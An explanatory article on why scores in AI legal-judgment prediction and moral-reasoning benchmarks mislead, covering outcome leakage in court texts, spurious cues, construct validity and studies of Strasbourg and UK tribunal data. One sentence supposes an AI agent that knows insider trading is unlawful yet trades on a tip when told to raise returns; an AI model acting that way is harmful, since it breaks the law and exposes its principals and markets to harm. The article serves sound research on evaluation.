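# Pitfalls in Measuring AI Legal and Moral Reasoning

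## What a score in legal or moral reasoning is meant to show

A test of legal or moral reasoning for AI presents a system with a set of cases and compares its answers with those the test's makers count as correct. The cases may come from court records or professional exams, or they may be vignettes, which are short written scenarios that call for a judgment. This work goes back to the 1950s, when political scientists first tried to predict court decisions with formulas. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can apply a statute, tell right from wrong, or follow the law while carrying out a task.

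The result is usually a single number, and people draw broad conclusions from it. In 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) recounts the speculation that followed about the end of the legal profession. But a model can get a high score in several ways, only some of which involve reasoning.

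### How a benchmark produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on the same material. Each item has a label, the answer that counts as correct. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Each item has a few words naming the claim, such as discrimination due to age, and a short summary of the facts. The label is "win", "loss" or "other", where "other" covers outcomes such as an order to submit more evidence.

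Researchers split the items into a training set and a test set. In training, the program receives texts with their labels and adjusts itself until it can predict the labels from the texts. In testing, it receives only the texts, and the researchers check its answers against labels it has not seen. Watson and colleagues used 32,030 claims for training and 1,128 for testing, and they kept all the claims from any one judgment in the same set so that no program was tested on a case it had trained on. A large language model can do without such a training set, since a user can describe the task to it, but it has already been trained on a vast body of text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

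The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the answer matches the label. A program that gets 80 of 100 verdicts right has an accuracy of 80%. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, the score of a simple rule or restricted model used for comparison. Of the employment claims, 48.8% were lost, 39.5% were won and 11.7% ended another way, so a program that always answers "lost" has an accuracy of 48.8%.

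To expose programs like that one, Watson and colleagues report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases and false alarms in each class and then averages the classes equally. It takes two quantities for each class. Precision is the share of the program's "lost" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the claims really lost that the program caught. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

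For the program that always answers "lost", precision in the "lost" class is 0.488 and recall is 1, because it misses no lost claim. F1 is 2 × 0.488 × 1 / 1.488, or about 0.66. The program never answers "won" or "other", so its F1 in both of those classes is 0. The average of the three F1 scores is about 0.22, less than half the program's accuracy of 0.488.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A program that picks one of the three answers at random has an accuracy of 33%, below the 48.8% of a program that always gives the same answer, but its macro-F1 is higher, at about 0.31. Neither program uses any employment law. The best system that Watson and colleagues trained reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, and two legal experts who saw the same short texts scored about 0.51.

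### How a good score can mislead

Watson and colleagues warn against taking that lead over the experts as a sign of better legal reasoning. One reason is outcome leakage, which occurs when the test input contains information that exists only because somebody already knows the outcome. If a case summary contains the words "failed to establish", a tribunal has already judged the evidence insufficient, and the summary reveals the verdict.

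Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, has a similar effect. A model trained on text that includes a famous judgment can recall who won without considering either side's argument.

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not a legal or moral reason for it. For example, if most wrongdoers in a set of moral vignettes happen to have men's names, the name is a spurious cue. Shortcut learning means scoring well by using such cues, or leakage, instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. A program that condemned every act by a man would score well on those vignettes without any sound moral reasoning.

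Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. The bar exam is the standard legal example. Examiners assume that the skills a person shows by passing it carry over to serving clients. Critics have long doubted this even for people, since the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skill. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the doubt is greater for language models, because subject knowledge is where they are strong, and because a model trained on thousands of similar questions can pass with shallower reasoning than a human candidate. They accept that shallow reasoning may be enough for some uses, such as a chatbot that helps candidates prepare for the exam.

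In psychological testing, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself, as Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, so evidence that an exam sorts human candidates well does not transfer to a machine that produces plausible answers.

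### Prediction, reasoning and compliance

Since validity attaches to an interpretation, it matters which one is on the table. People use scores in law and morals to support three quite different claims:

- Prediction: the system can predict what a court, or a crowd of people, will say.
- Reasoning: the system reaches its conclusion from the reasons that bear on it.
- Compliance: the system acts within a norm when it has a task to do.

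Prediction without reasoning has a famous demonstration. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, set out to forecast every case pending before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2002. Their statistical model drew on the 628 earlier cases of the same nine justices and used six facts about each new one: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the ruling below leaned liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. Against it stood 83 legal experts, who could read the briefs and anything else they liked. The model forecast 75.0% of the outcomes correctly, and 59.1% of the experts' forecasts were right. (On the votes of individual justices the experts came out slightly ahead, 67.9% to 66.7%, and Martin and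 colleagues caution that one term is a small sample.)

The authors describe the model's inputs as "indifferent to law", and two of its forecasts show what this means. In 2003 the Court decided two cases on the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one about undergraduates and one about the law school. The six variables had the same values in both cases, so the model forecast that Justice O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. It was right about the undergraduate case and wrong about the law school case. O'Connor voted differently because the undergraduate scheme awarded points automatically while the law school considered each applicant individually, a difference that none of the model's variables captured.

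Reasoning that does not predict the outcome is just as common. A dissenting judge reasons from statutes and precedents but is outvoted. If a moral benchmark's labels record the majority's verdict, a respondent who gives careful reasons for a minority view is marked wrong.

A system's ability to forecast judgments and weigh reasons does not show whether it will comply with the law. Among the threats to validity, Lin lists a "behavioral-report disconnect", in which a model's answers to questions about itself do not predict its behavior on tasks that should draw on the same trait. Lin's example is a model that scores high on a conscientiousness questionnaire but shows no matching pattern in completing tasks or meeting deadlines. Similarly, an AI agent might correctly explain why insider trading is unlawful, forecast that a court would convict, and then trade on a tip when instructed to raise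 returns. A system can also comply without either ability, as a payment program does when a fixed ceiling keeps it within the legal limit.

In machine learning, "prediction" means assigning an item to a class, so a model can "predict" a verdict that is ten years old. Lawyers use the word for future outcomes. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, consider this more than a difference in terminology, since a lawyer can simply look up the outcome of a decided case. They found that most published studies do not forecast anything in the lawyer's sense.

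### From jurimetrics to Strasbourg

Legal judgment prediction, the task of having a program output a court's decision from text or data about the case, is older than the methods it now uses. Kort (1957), in *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, studied appeals by people convicted without a lawyer. Under *Betts v. Brady*, the precedent at the time, a state had to provide a poor defendant with counsel only where the circumstances made a trial without it unfair, so decisions depended heavily on the facts. Kort took some of the decided cases, identified the facts that seemed to have influenced the justices, used a formula to give each fact a numerical value, and used those values to predict the decisions in the remaining cases. Kort deliberately ignored the Court's reasoning but used facts that the justices had emphasized in their opinions, so even this early study took its inputs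 from texts that did not exist until the Court had decided.

Lawyers were divided about the idea. Lee Loevinger, who had coined the word "jurimetrics" for the scientific study of legal problems, was sympathetic, but in a 1961 speech, *Jurimetrics*, he called the hope for a machine that would predict decisions with reasonable accuracy unfounded. Two observations from that speech still hold. The greatest uncertainty in most cases is about what a court will take the facts to be, so a forecaster who starts from settled facts leaves out the hard part. And people most need forecasts before any lawsuit. By Loevinger's rough figures, fewer than a quarter of potential suits reached a court, about a fifth of those went to trial, and under a tenth of the trials led to an appeal. Appellate decisions, the researchers' favourite subject, therefore accounted for less than half of one percent of the situations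 in which a lawyer has to predict something.

The following year Frederick Wiener attacked computer prediction in the *American Bar Association Journal* as "Nonsense Cubed—and Worse", and Reed Lawlor defended it there. Like Kort, Lawlor believed that the right-to-counsel decisions followed a measurable pattern, though most commentators saw the results as nearly arbitrary. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), a unanimous Supreme Court overruled *Betts v. Brady*, which ended the line of decisions the pattern described. Baade (1963), in the *Foreword* to a symposium on jurimetrics, argued that if the analysis had impressed the justices, they might have adopted the pattern as their rule, turning a description of past behaviour into law. He also suspected that in a living legal system the law might change too fast for such work to record anything but history.

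For decades, most researchers continued to predict decisions from hand-coded variables, as Martin and colleagues had. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) shifted the focus to text. The court, in Strasbourg, examines complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and it tells applicants that its judgments are binding on the state concerned. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights*, individuals may bring complaints against any of 46 countries once they have used up every appeal at home. The judges decide whether the state violated a particular article of the Convention, which gives researchers a convenient yes-or-no label.

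The judgments also follow a fixed layout, so a program can split them into parts. Aletras and colleagues removed the part that announces the outcome and measured how well the words of each remaining part, taken alone, separated violations from non-violations.

| Part of the judgment | What it contains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The steps before the Strasbourg court, with general details about the applicant | 0.73 |
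| The facts: circumstances of the case | The events and the proceedings at home, as the court recounts them | 0.76 |
| The facts: relevant law | National and international provisions other than the Convention's own articles | 0.73 |
| The law | The parties' arguments and the court's reasons | 0.62 |
| Operative provisions | The outcome | Removed |

The data were 584 judgments under three articles (torture and inhuman treatment, fair trial, and private and family life). Half were violations, so random guessing would score 50%. The program counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and grouped them into 30 "topics", clusters of phrases that tend to appear in the same cases. A support vector machine, a method that learns a weight for every feature and adds the weights up, sorted the cases. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the judgments, tested it on the remaining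 tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test. Aletras and colleagues report that topics combined with the circumstances of the case gave the best result, with an average accuracy of 79%.

Aletras and colleagues suggested that judges may respond mainly to facts, as the school of thought known as legal realism holds, because the facts predicted the outcome better than the legal arguments did. The comparison is shaky because 360 of the 584 judgments had no separate law section, which would lower that section's score regardless of what judges respond to. Aletras and colleagues attribute the gaps to inadmissible complaints, which end without a violation, but only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so at least 68 gaps must have another cause. They also advise against reading much into the law section's low score.

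A larger caveat is that the court itself writes the circumstances of the case, the part of the judgment that gave the best predictions, and chooses which facts to treat as relevant. Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may fit an outcome the court already preferred. They thought this risk was limited because the court mostly relies on the findings of national courts and the parties seldom dispute the account. They would rather have used the applications and briefs that the parties file beforehand, but had no access to them, so they used the published judgments instead, assuming that the two kinds of text are similar enough.

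## Court texts written after the decision

Courts publish their judgments but seldom the case files behind them, so most later research on predicting court decisions assumes, as Aletras and colleagues did, that judgments can substitute for the parties' filings. This assumption is doubtful because much of a court's work is replacing the parties' accounts with its own.

### How an outcome gets into the facts

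Before a court hearing, there is no single text that a program could take as "the facts". Medvedeva and McBride describe litigation as a process in which each side revises its account to counter the other's, and witnesses depart from what they said earlier. For example, a warehouse worker claiming unpaid overtime might write in the claim form that a manager promised extra pay for Saturdays. The employer answers that nobody promised anything, the worker adds detail in response, and the manager gives a third version at the hearing.

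If the tribunal believes the worker, its judgment will state that the manager agreed in March to pay time and a half. If it believes the employer, it will state that the parties made no agreement about Saturdays. Either statement looks like background but nearly settles the claim. A lawyer who advised the worker before the hearing had neither finding to rely on. By the time the facts section is written, the tribunal has resolved the uncertainty that Loevinger thought greatest.

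The tribunal also leaves things out. Courts care about facts only so far as they bear on the legal rules that the court considers relevant, so a quarrel over shift patterns that fills half the claim form may vanish. What remains depends on the rule that decided the case. If the tribunal dismissed the claim because the worker filed it too late, the facts section may consist mostly of dates. A program could learn that short accounts full of dates usually belong to lost claims, and it would need no telltale word such as "failed" to do so. (Anyone who writes a moral vignette makes a similar selection when deciding which details the reader gets to see.)

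The person who writes a judgment's account of the facts knows how the case ended. Tippett and colleagues, whom Medvedeva and McBride quote, call the facts in judgments "highly selective summaries of the original case record", tailored for consistency with the decision. Some of this tailoring may be in the choice of single words. A judge who has rejected a witness's evidence will probably write that the witness "alleged" something, while a judge who accepted it may write "explained".

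None of this is misconduct, since a judgment is supposed to resolve disputes and leave out irrelevant details. The problem arises when a researcher treats the finished account as if it had been available before the decision. *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2018) raised this objection to the Strasbourg study by Aletras and colleagues, arguing that a program trained on such texts may learn how courts justify their decisions afterwards rather than what leads to them. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues, 2021) reports that the study's input also still contained arguments by the court that referred to the outcome, which made the results look better than they were.

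### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) proposed that researchers avoid the word "prediction", because it covers so much, and say which of three tasks they are performing.

| Task | What the program receives | What a good program is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The whole judgment, including the passage that states the result | Counting results across many judgments, such as how often courts order an eviction |
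| Outcome-based categorisation | Text that the court produced with its decision, minus any statement of the result | Finding out which facts and arguments go along with which results |
| Outcome forecasting | Only material that existed before the decision | Estimating how a pending case will end |

A program that is excellent at identification can be useless at forecasting. Researchers can also mix the tasks accidentally. If they intend to test categorisation but fail to remove the sentences that state the result from some cases, they test identification in those cases.

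Kapoor and colleagues describe the literature as mostly identification, in which the typical paper "predicted" a verdict from text that contained it. They are summarizing a survey by Medvedeva and McBride, who describe something closer to categorisation, in which the usual input was the facts section, sometimes with the court's reasoning added. Researchers can fix the first problem by deleting the verdict from the text, but they can't recover the parties' competing stories by deleting parts of a facts section.

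The user can even supply part of the decision. Collenette and colleagues built a decision tree from the factors that the Strasbourg court considers in fair-trial cases. For a new case, the program works out the result from the user's answers to questions about those factors. Medvedeva and McBride point out that only a judge can answer those questions with authority.

Medvedeva and McBride argue that researchers may train on whatever helps, including judgments, as long as the test uses only what people have before the decision. What people have depends on who they are. Someone considering a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights has a personal version of events and the rulings of the national courts, usually in the language of the country concerned. A large law firm has its own written submissions. Most papers say only that the intended users are "legal professionals", so readers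 can't tell which of these inputs the test should have used.

### What forecasting studies score

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023. Of these, 78 study Chinese courts and at least 27 study the Strasbourg court. Many report accuracy or F1 above 90%. The highest figures mentioned in the survey are 99% for French courts and 98% for the Strasbourg court, which would make the problem look nearly solved.

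Only 12 of the 171 papers, about 7%, used data that suit forecasting, and seven of the 12 used text. (Three more might qualify, but their data are private.) Their scores are much lower:

| What the program had to go on | Reported score |
|---|---|
| The Strasbourg court's own summaries of pending complaints | Accuracy of 75%, and 65% to 68% in a later study |
| The lower court's decision, to forecast the appeal | F1 of 57% in one study, correlation of 0.37 in another |
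| Plaintiffs' claims | Accuracy of 67% |
| Complaint documents | Accuracy of 61% |
| Legal briefs | Correlation of 0.48 |
| Facts about US Supreme Court cases, coded by experts | Accuracy of 70% in two studies |
| The same kind of facts plus the oral argument | Accuracy of 74% |
| Supreme Court data plus weather and news trends | Accuracy of up to 79% |

The correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the guesses are unrelated to the outcomes. The percentages range from 57% to 79%, so the highest result from a forecasting study is more than ten points below the scores above 90% that other papers report.

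These figures come from different courts, however, and some courts are surely easier to predict than others. A French court and the US Supreme Court hear different sorts of cases. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the texts requires using the same cases and changing only what the program receives.

### The same cases before and after the decision

The Strasbourg court publishes a document about some of its cases before it rules on them, often years before. When the court does not dismiss a complaint at the outset, it may send this document, known as a communicated case, to the government concerned. It does so for roughly 15% to 20% of applications. The document summarizes the events as the applicant describes them and contains questions for the government, such as whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues)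 presents a public website that uses these documents to forecast pending cases and later shows how the court decided.

In the 2021 experiment, Medvedeva and colleagues matched communicated cases to the decisions that followed and trained the same programs twice, once on the communicated documents and once on the facts sections of the final judgments. Both versions used the same cases and labels. The researchers labeled each case by whether the court found a violation of at least one article of the Convention, and they always tested the programs on cases from a later year than the training cases.

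The result that people usually cite is for 2019. Hierarchical BERT, a neural language model that processes a case one fact at a time and then combines the results, reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the facts from final judgments. On the communicated documents for the same 540 cases it reached 0.64. In no other year did this model show so wide a gap:

| Test year | Hierarchical BERT, judgment facts | Hierarchical BERT, communicated cases | Support vector machine, judgment facts | Support vector machine, communicated cases |
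|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In each year from 2016 to 2018, the neural model scored 0.16 to 0.18 lower than it did on judgment facts, which is probably closer to the usual difference than the 0.28 in 2019. The gap closed in 2020 because the scores on judgment facts fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues compared 2020 with earlier years on case length, vocabulary, mix of countries and court policies. They found nothing unusual and treat the year as an anomaly they cannot explain.

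The table also shows that from 2016 to 2019 the neural model beat the older support vector machine by 0.05 to 0.13 on judgment facts, but the two were never more than 0.02 apart on communicated cases. Researchers who measure progress on judgment texts could therefore report steady improvement without getting any better at forecasting.

It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to leakage. Medvedeva and colleagues first considered whether length explained it, since the facts run to about 2,000 words in a judgment and about 1,800 in a communicated case. They cut the judgment facts to match, and the support vector machine did about as well as before. They infer that the final ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. The program's weights also support this inference. The 100 most influential phrases averaged about 2.5 words for judgments and 1.4 for communicated cases. The program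 relied more on longer pieces of set wording with judgments, and more on single words and ordinary terms such as "public prosecutor" with communicated cases.

But a communicated case also contains less information, because it gives only the applicant's side, before the government has replied. Any forecaster would therefore do worse on communicated cases, even if judgment facts did not leak the outcome. The 2019 results show signs of this. On communicated cases, the support vector machine had an F1 of 0.73 for violations and only 0.57 for non-violations, while on judgment facts the two scores were almost equal (0.79 and 0.80). This gap would be expected if the missing material were the government's defence. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns users of JURI SAYS that its forecasts rest on a partial account of what the judges will consider.

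The design may also have had an opposite effect, because Medvedeva and colleagues counted complaints that the court had found inadmissible on their merits as non-violations. An admissibility decision differs in format from a full judgment, so a program given the court's later text may have classified cases partly by format. If so, part of the 0.92 reflects document type. Separating all these effects would require a complete text written before the decision, such as both parties' full submissions.

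Medvedeva and colleagues describe a smaller experiment in which a program's score rose as its input included more human judgment. Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. The text of the complaint alone gave an F1 of 0.52 at best. Adding other data, such as the lawyer's history, raised it to 0.55, and also adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. Those codes are fair to use for a prediction made after intake, but they already reflect a staff member's first judgment of the case.

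### An audit of tribunal decisions

In Britain, researchers rarely get to see a worker's claim form or the employer's response. Watson and colleagues therefore used published decisions and tried to identify language in them that reveals the outcome. In their July 2026 study of 33,158 employment claims, they measured how much of a program's score depends on that language and how much remains when it is removed.

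The programs received a summary of each case's facts and a few words naming each claim, rather than the full judgment. A language model had written the summaries for an earlier project, averaging about 80 words each, under instructions to leave out the outcome. A second model, DeepSeek, extracted the words naming each claim. A language model also labelled the training claims, but a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled all 1,128 test claims.

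Two other experts, doctoral students who specialize in employment law, saw only the short texts. They predicted each outcome and marked any text that revealed it. Between them, they marked 289 of the 1,128 claims (25.6%), even though the summaries were supposed to leave out the outcomes. Watson and colleagues call these claims "leaky" and the other 839 "clean". All but one of the standard programs scored substantially higher on the leaky claims. The exception counted single words, so it missed phrases such as "judgment for claimant", which reveal the outcome even though each word in them can appear in any case.

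Leaky claims might be easier for other reasons, for example because they are more clear-cut. So Watson and colleagues went on to manipulate the wording. Their best program counted three-word phrases, used the 5,000 most frequent ones, and learned a weight for each. They had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases by whether they plausibly disclosed the result, without showing it the weights or the outcomes. It flagged 200, or 4%. Those phrases were more likely than the rest to carry very large weights. "Claimant failed to" counted heavily towards a loss, for example, and "unauthorised deduction from" towards a win. Three experiments followed, with scores here on a scale from 0 to 100:

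| Condition | What it tests | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The starting point | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 phrases | Whether leaks are enough for a good score | 56.07 |
| Trained on full text, the 200 phrases masked in the test | Whether the trained program relies on them | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | Whether a program can do without them | 61.62 |
| Human experts with the same short texts | A human comparison | About 51 |

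A program given only the suspect phrases outscored the experts by about five points. The experts had read the same phrases, but they lacked the 32,030 labelled claims from which the program learned how often each kind of wording goes with a win, and their instructions allowed about a minute and a half per claim. A high score can evidently come from a short list of giveaway phrases rather than from expertise.

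Yet the model performed almost as well without the giveaway phrases. Masking them in the test data lowered its score by 1.42 points, and retraining without them reduced the loss to 0.65 points. These differences are small for a test of this size, where one percentage point of accuracy is about eleven claims. Watson and colleagues conclude that published decisions remain usable for research if researchers treat them as potentially contaminated and audit them. They recommend checking whether the most heavily weighted phrases are retrospective, whether scores are higher on leaky cases, and whether performance holds up once the retrospective phrases are removed.

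### How far the audit reaches

The optimistic part of this conclusion depends on the retrained program having extracted "genuine legal signals", as Watson and colleagues say it did. It may have, but their experiments would have produced much the same results if it had found other leaks.

The masking removed only the phrases on the list, and the list's accuracy is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases. They agreed 73% of the time on whether a phrase was a leak. DeepSeek's verdicts matched the candidate's on 67% of the phrases and the professor's on 53%, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Watson and colleagues reply that the list need not be precise for the experiments, as long as it is rich in revealing phrases. For masking, however, the concern is leaks that the list missed. The sample provides little evidence about these because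 it included only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had judged harmless.

The list may also include phrases that do not reveal the outcome. Workers in Britain bring claims for "unauthorised deductions from wages", so a claimant could write "unauthorised deduction from" on the form before any hearing. If the phrase predicts a win because it identifies the type of claim, a lawyer could properly take that information into account. Some of the 56.07 points that Watson and colleagues attribute to leakage would then come from legitimate information.

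Some of the claims in the clean group probably leak the outcome too. Watson and colleagues describe the leaky group as covering explicit and implicit leakage, but the experts' written guidance was to mark texts in which the outcome was "explicitly revealed". A summary that only hinted at the result would have stayed in the clean group.

The selection of facts is the hardest problem, because masking words can't correct for what was left out. If a tribunal rejected an overtime claim for lateness and its judgment therefore concentrates on dates, deleting "failed to" doesn't change that emphasis. In this study, the judge selected facts when writing the decision, and a language model selected from them again when condensing the finished text. The audit does show that the 62-point score did not depend mainly on crude giveaways. What else it depended on is still unknown, and only documents from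 before the decision could settle the question.

(DeepSeek also took the test as a predictor. It scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five, behind the phrase counter, although it may have met some of these public judgments in training.)

### A dataset that its makers had to rebuild

Removing leaks is laborious, as an appendix to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) shows in unusual detail. The study is mainly about how much of people's taste in stories, jokes or research papers anyone can put into words. The researchers also collected American court cases, but kept them out of the main results because a court ruling is not a preference about a creative product.

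The first version of the dataset had about 91,000 cases, and a language model trained on it scored an AUC of about 0.818. AUC is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen won case above a randomly chosen lost one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was inflated because the software that extracted the facts had copied verdicts, awards and back pay into them. Also, between 17% and 22% of the opinions in each group were written after the main decision, on matters such as lawyers' fees or motions to overturn a verdict. A dispute over the winner's fees makes it fairly clear who won. The filter meant to select substantive opinions had made the problem worse by favouring documents that contained words about outcomes.

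Spangher and colleagues started again from about 1.16 million district court opinions. They removed the late opinions and the settlements, told a language model to extract only events from before the ruling, and revised those instructions over six rounds. To check for leaks, they asked a separate model to name the winner from the extracted facts, and they kept correcting the data until they found no real leaks.

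A simple word count across the whole collection still found some cues to the outcome, including stock sentences about sending a case back for reconsideration and boilerplate from the passages where plaintiffs list what they want. These cues became noticeable only across thousands of cases, which is a reason to distrust any audit that relies on people reading cases one at a time. Spangher and colleagues also removed cues that came from the make-up of the collection, such as cases of people without a lawyer, who seldom won.

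One leak came from the language model that wrote the case summaries rather than from the courts. When the researchers read 60 cases by hand, they found that 5 of the 20 accounts in one group were fiction. The source documents were forms by which the parties had agreed to send a case back. They contained no facts, so the model had filled the gap with a story from a template. Four of the five stories belonged to cases with the positive label, so an invented story had become a sign of a favourable outcome. The researchers then removed 2,639 of the group's 52,841 cases, and 94% of those removed had the positive label. The score of a word-counting program fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while that of the large model fell only from 0.784 to 0.782. Any project that has a language model write its case summaries, as the tribunal study did, could contain leaks of this kind.

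After the repairs, the large model scored 0.782 in that group and 0.797 in another, down from 0.818 at the start. The drop is a poor measure of the leakage because the cases and the balance of outcomes had also changed. In the second group, the labels had changed too. Spangher and colleagues relabelled all 11,177 of its cases and found 1,139 false positives and 164 results recorded the wrong way round. The score then rose from 0.771 to 0.797, so the wrong labels had been lowering the results even as leaks inflated them.

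They also tested directly whether judges' wording gives the outcome away, by measuring how well the tone of an account predicts the result without the rest of its content. Across three groups of cases, tone alone reached an AUC of 0.627, 0.603 and 0.551. Breaking the results down by stage of proceedings, with two figures for each stage, makes them more telling:

| Stage | Where the account of the facts comes from | AUC from tone alone |
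|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss (the defendant asks the court to reject the case at the outset) | The plaintiff's complaint | 0.573 and 0.538 |
| Summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) | The court's opinion on the motion | 0.601 and 0.527 |
| Trial | The judge's findings, written after the decision | 0.718 and 0.656 |

Tone predicts the outcome best in cases where a judge decided the facts and then wrote them up. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the last step in the overtime example, and it appeared in data that had already passed the leak check. Spangher and colleagues find the figures somewhat reassuring, because most of their cases ended before trial, where tone predicts the outcome only weakly, and in every group tone accounts for less than half of what the large model can predict. They subtract the effect of tone when they report how much the model has learned,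 but this does not correct for the selection of facts, since a judge can leave out an inconvenient fact and still write neutrally.

For a further set of tribunals, the researchers used only documents written before the decision, which excludes the judge's tone and choice of facts. This alone did not make the scores trustworthy. For one tribunal, the AUC fell from 0.759 to 0.625 once no petitioner appeared in both the training and test sets, because the program's predictions had relied partly on the petitioner's identity.

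## Accidental cues in court datasets

Details in a text can reveal the outcome even when the writer was not describing a result, as the petitioners' names did. Such cues usually come from how researchers assembled a dataset, and they are easy to miss because they look like formalities.

### A stock sentence in Strasbourg judgments

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identified several such cues in an existing dataset of the court's cases. The task was to read the facts section and predict whether the court had found any violation of the Convention. The training set had 7,100 cases, split almost evenly between the two answers. But of the 3,549 cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were applications that the court had declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant filed too late. In those cases the court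 does not examine whether anyone violated the applicant's rights. It had examined and rejected the complaint in only the other 941.

Full judgments and inadmissibility decisions have different layouts. A full judgment gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in the procedure section, before the facts. An inadmissibility decision gives them at the start of the facts section, in a sentence roughly like "The applicant, Mr A., is a Polish national, represented by Mr B., a lawyer practising in Warsaw". The dataset contains only the facts sections, so this sentence appears only in inadmissible cases. The facts section of a full judgment also starts at a higher paragraph number, because the procedure section comes first. Inadmissible cases also tend to be shorter, because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss them.

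| Feature of the training texts | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| First paragraph number, on average | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Number of sentences, on average | 55 | 35 |

From these figures, a rule that predicts "no violation" whenever the word "represented" appears, and "violation" otherwise, would be right on about three quarters of the training cases. Someone who treated this pattern as a fact about litigation would conclude that hiring a lawyer hurts the applicant.

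Santosh and colleagues trained a neural network on these texts, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 0.51, about chance level. They also found that inserting "represented" into the text of a violation case could flip a trained network's answer. The identity of the accused state was another cue, because some states appeared more often in one class than in the other.

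### Removing the cues with an expert's help

Paragraph numbers are easier to delete than a text's length or words that nobody has yet identified as a problem. Santosh and colleagues therefore began by finding which words predicted the outcome. They used decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions such as whether the text contains "represented", and limited each tree to three questions in a row. They recorded the words each tree used, removed them from the texts and grew another tree on what was left, repeating this several times. Even the first trees scored close to large neural networks.

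An expert on the Strasbourg court, who co-wrote the paper, then sorted the words by whether a lawyer could use each one, on its own, in a legal argument. For this task the expert rejected eight: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of them belong to the stock opening. Sorting a short list takes an expert much less time than marking the relevant passages in thousands of judgments.

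The last step, adversarial training, makes a network worse at detecting the rejected cues. The first part of such a network turns a text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the second part predicts the outcome from those numbers. Santosh and colleagues added further parts that try to guess the cues from the same numbers: whether each rejected word is present, which state is accused, and how long the text is. Training improves these guessers while adjusting the first part of the network so that they fail. The first part is trained to minimize

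error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in guessing the cue

where λ sets how strongly the training suppresses the cue, and the formula has one such term for each cue. If training succeeds, the representation still helps to predict violations but no longer reveals whether "represented" was in the text.

To check whether the network now relied on better material, the researchers estimated how much each paragraph had contributed to its answer and compared the paragraphs that contributed most with those that experts had marked as relevant. If the experts had marked five paragraphs in a case, the score was the share of the network's top five that the experts had also marked. The table gives results for the original task and for a harder one, predicting which articles the court found violated.

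| Version of the network | Any violation: macro-F1 | Any violation: agreement with experts | Which articles: macro-F1 | Which articles: agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs picked at random | | 28.2% | | 36.7% |
| Original | 0.812 | 29.7% | 0.588 | 40.1% |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 0.827 | 31.5% | 0.584 | 41.9% |
| Numbers deleted, state suppressed | 0.812 | 33.4% | 0.564 | 43.6% |
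| Numbers deleted, length suppressed | 0.820 | 33.6% | 0.589 | 43.1% |
| Numbers deleted, words suppressed | 0.820 | 33.8% | 0.585 | 44.5% |
| All of these | 0.815 | 34.5% | 0.581 | 46.0% |

The original network picked out the experts' paragraphs hardly more often than chance, despite a respectable macro-F1 of 0.812. Removing the cues barely changed that score, so the score could not have revealed the problem. Agreement with the experts rose by about five or six points but stayed below half. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network had switched, at least in part, to other cues that their method missed.

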